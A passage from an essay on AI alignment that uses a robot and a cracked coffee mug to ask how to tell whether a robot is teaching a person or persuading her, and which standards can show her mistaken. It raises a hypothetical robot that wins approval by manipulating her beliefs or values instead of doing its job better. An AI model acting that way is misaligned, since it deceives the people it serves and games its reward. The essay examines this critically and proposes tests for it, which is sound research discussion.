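This idea is attractive because it allows for the person to be wrong without having the robot overrule her. It is so far only a proposal, and one detail needs work. The robot would show her situations labelled with its estimate of her representation. But if she attends only to tilt and closeness, the labels will be numbers for tilt and closeness, and none will represent a crack. To teach her something new, the robot has to communicate in a way that goes beyond the features she already considers. For example,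 it could fill the mug, stand it on a paper towel and let her watch the stain spread.

A robot could also persuade her to care about something irrelevant. If it convinced her that the color of the table affects spills, their alignment score would be the same as if it had taught her about the crack. Her agreement is no better as a test, because she would agree in both cases.

One way to separate teaching from persuasion is to ask what would have happened if the robot had been wrong. The paper towel demonstration convinces her only if the mug leaks, because a sound mug leaves no stain, whereas a confident speech about porcelain would be equally convincing for any mug. Researchers could test this by having robots argue for both real and invented features. If people accepted 90% of the real features and 20% of the invented ones, they would mostly be learning. If they accepted 90% and 85%, the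 robot would be persuading them, even though most would still hold true beliefs about the real features.

They could also test people afterwards by asking them to pick out the leaking mugs from a new set without the robot. Someone who has learned about cracks should be able to do this, but someone who has only accepted the robot's word will do no better than before.

Neither test works well for values. If the robot tells her that she would be happier if she stopped worrying about her notes, there is no stain to look for, and she may come to agree just because it keeps saying so. She could spend time away from the robot and see whether she still agrees, or hear the opposite case from someone else. It would also help to know what the robot is rewarded for. A robot trained to earn her approval can do so by doing its job better or by making her easier to please, and the second may take less effort.

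### Every correction needs a standard

To decide that a person has made a mistake, a system has to compare her answer with something else. Huang and colleagues compare each rater with the others, and the robot with the paper towel compares a person's belief with a stain. But the other raters could be wrong, and the towel might have been damp already. Checking either one requires another standard, which could also be wrong. In practice, the candidates are outcomes, the person's later reflection, and other people.

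Outcomes are the best standard for the causal question. Whether a crack lets coffee through doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and an experiment with twenty mugs can show that both the user and the robot are wrong. Experiments can also answer the diagnostic question if they test the model, for example by moving the laptop off its blue mat. But people still have to judge which outcomes are worth predicting, as someone did in choosing to predict pain from knee X-rays.

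Later reflection is better suited to the value question. If a week with a quieter arm changes her mind about noise, her later answer is usually the better guide, because she has experienced more of what she is judging. But the robot may have worn down her objections, or she may have got used to something she was right to dislike. Reflection won't tell her how coffee behaves when it spills unless she also learns something new, and it won't tell her which pixels the model depends on.

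How much other people can settle depends on the question. The technician's opinion about tilt is useful evidence on the causal question, and several opinions are better than one unless they all contain the same mistake. On the diagnostic question, other people can suggest what to test, but the answer has to come from the test. On the value question, a friend's opinion can be evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't make it true. A colleague who objects to coffee passing close to his ear is making a decision that is partly his, not giving evidence about what she wants.

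The need for further standards does little harm on causal questions. Someone who doubts the paper towel can weigh the full mug, then weigh it again ten minutes later. A damp towel won't affect the scales, so if both tests indicate a leak, there probably is one, even if neither test is infallible.

Checks on values don't support each other in the same way. Suppose the woman has seen the stain and the scales and thought about it for a week. She tells the robot to keep using the cracked mug because it belonged to her grandmother, and says she'll put a saucer under it. Weighing the mug a third time won't help the robot check that preference, but it can ask her again next month.
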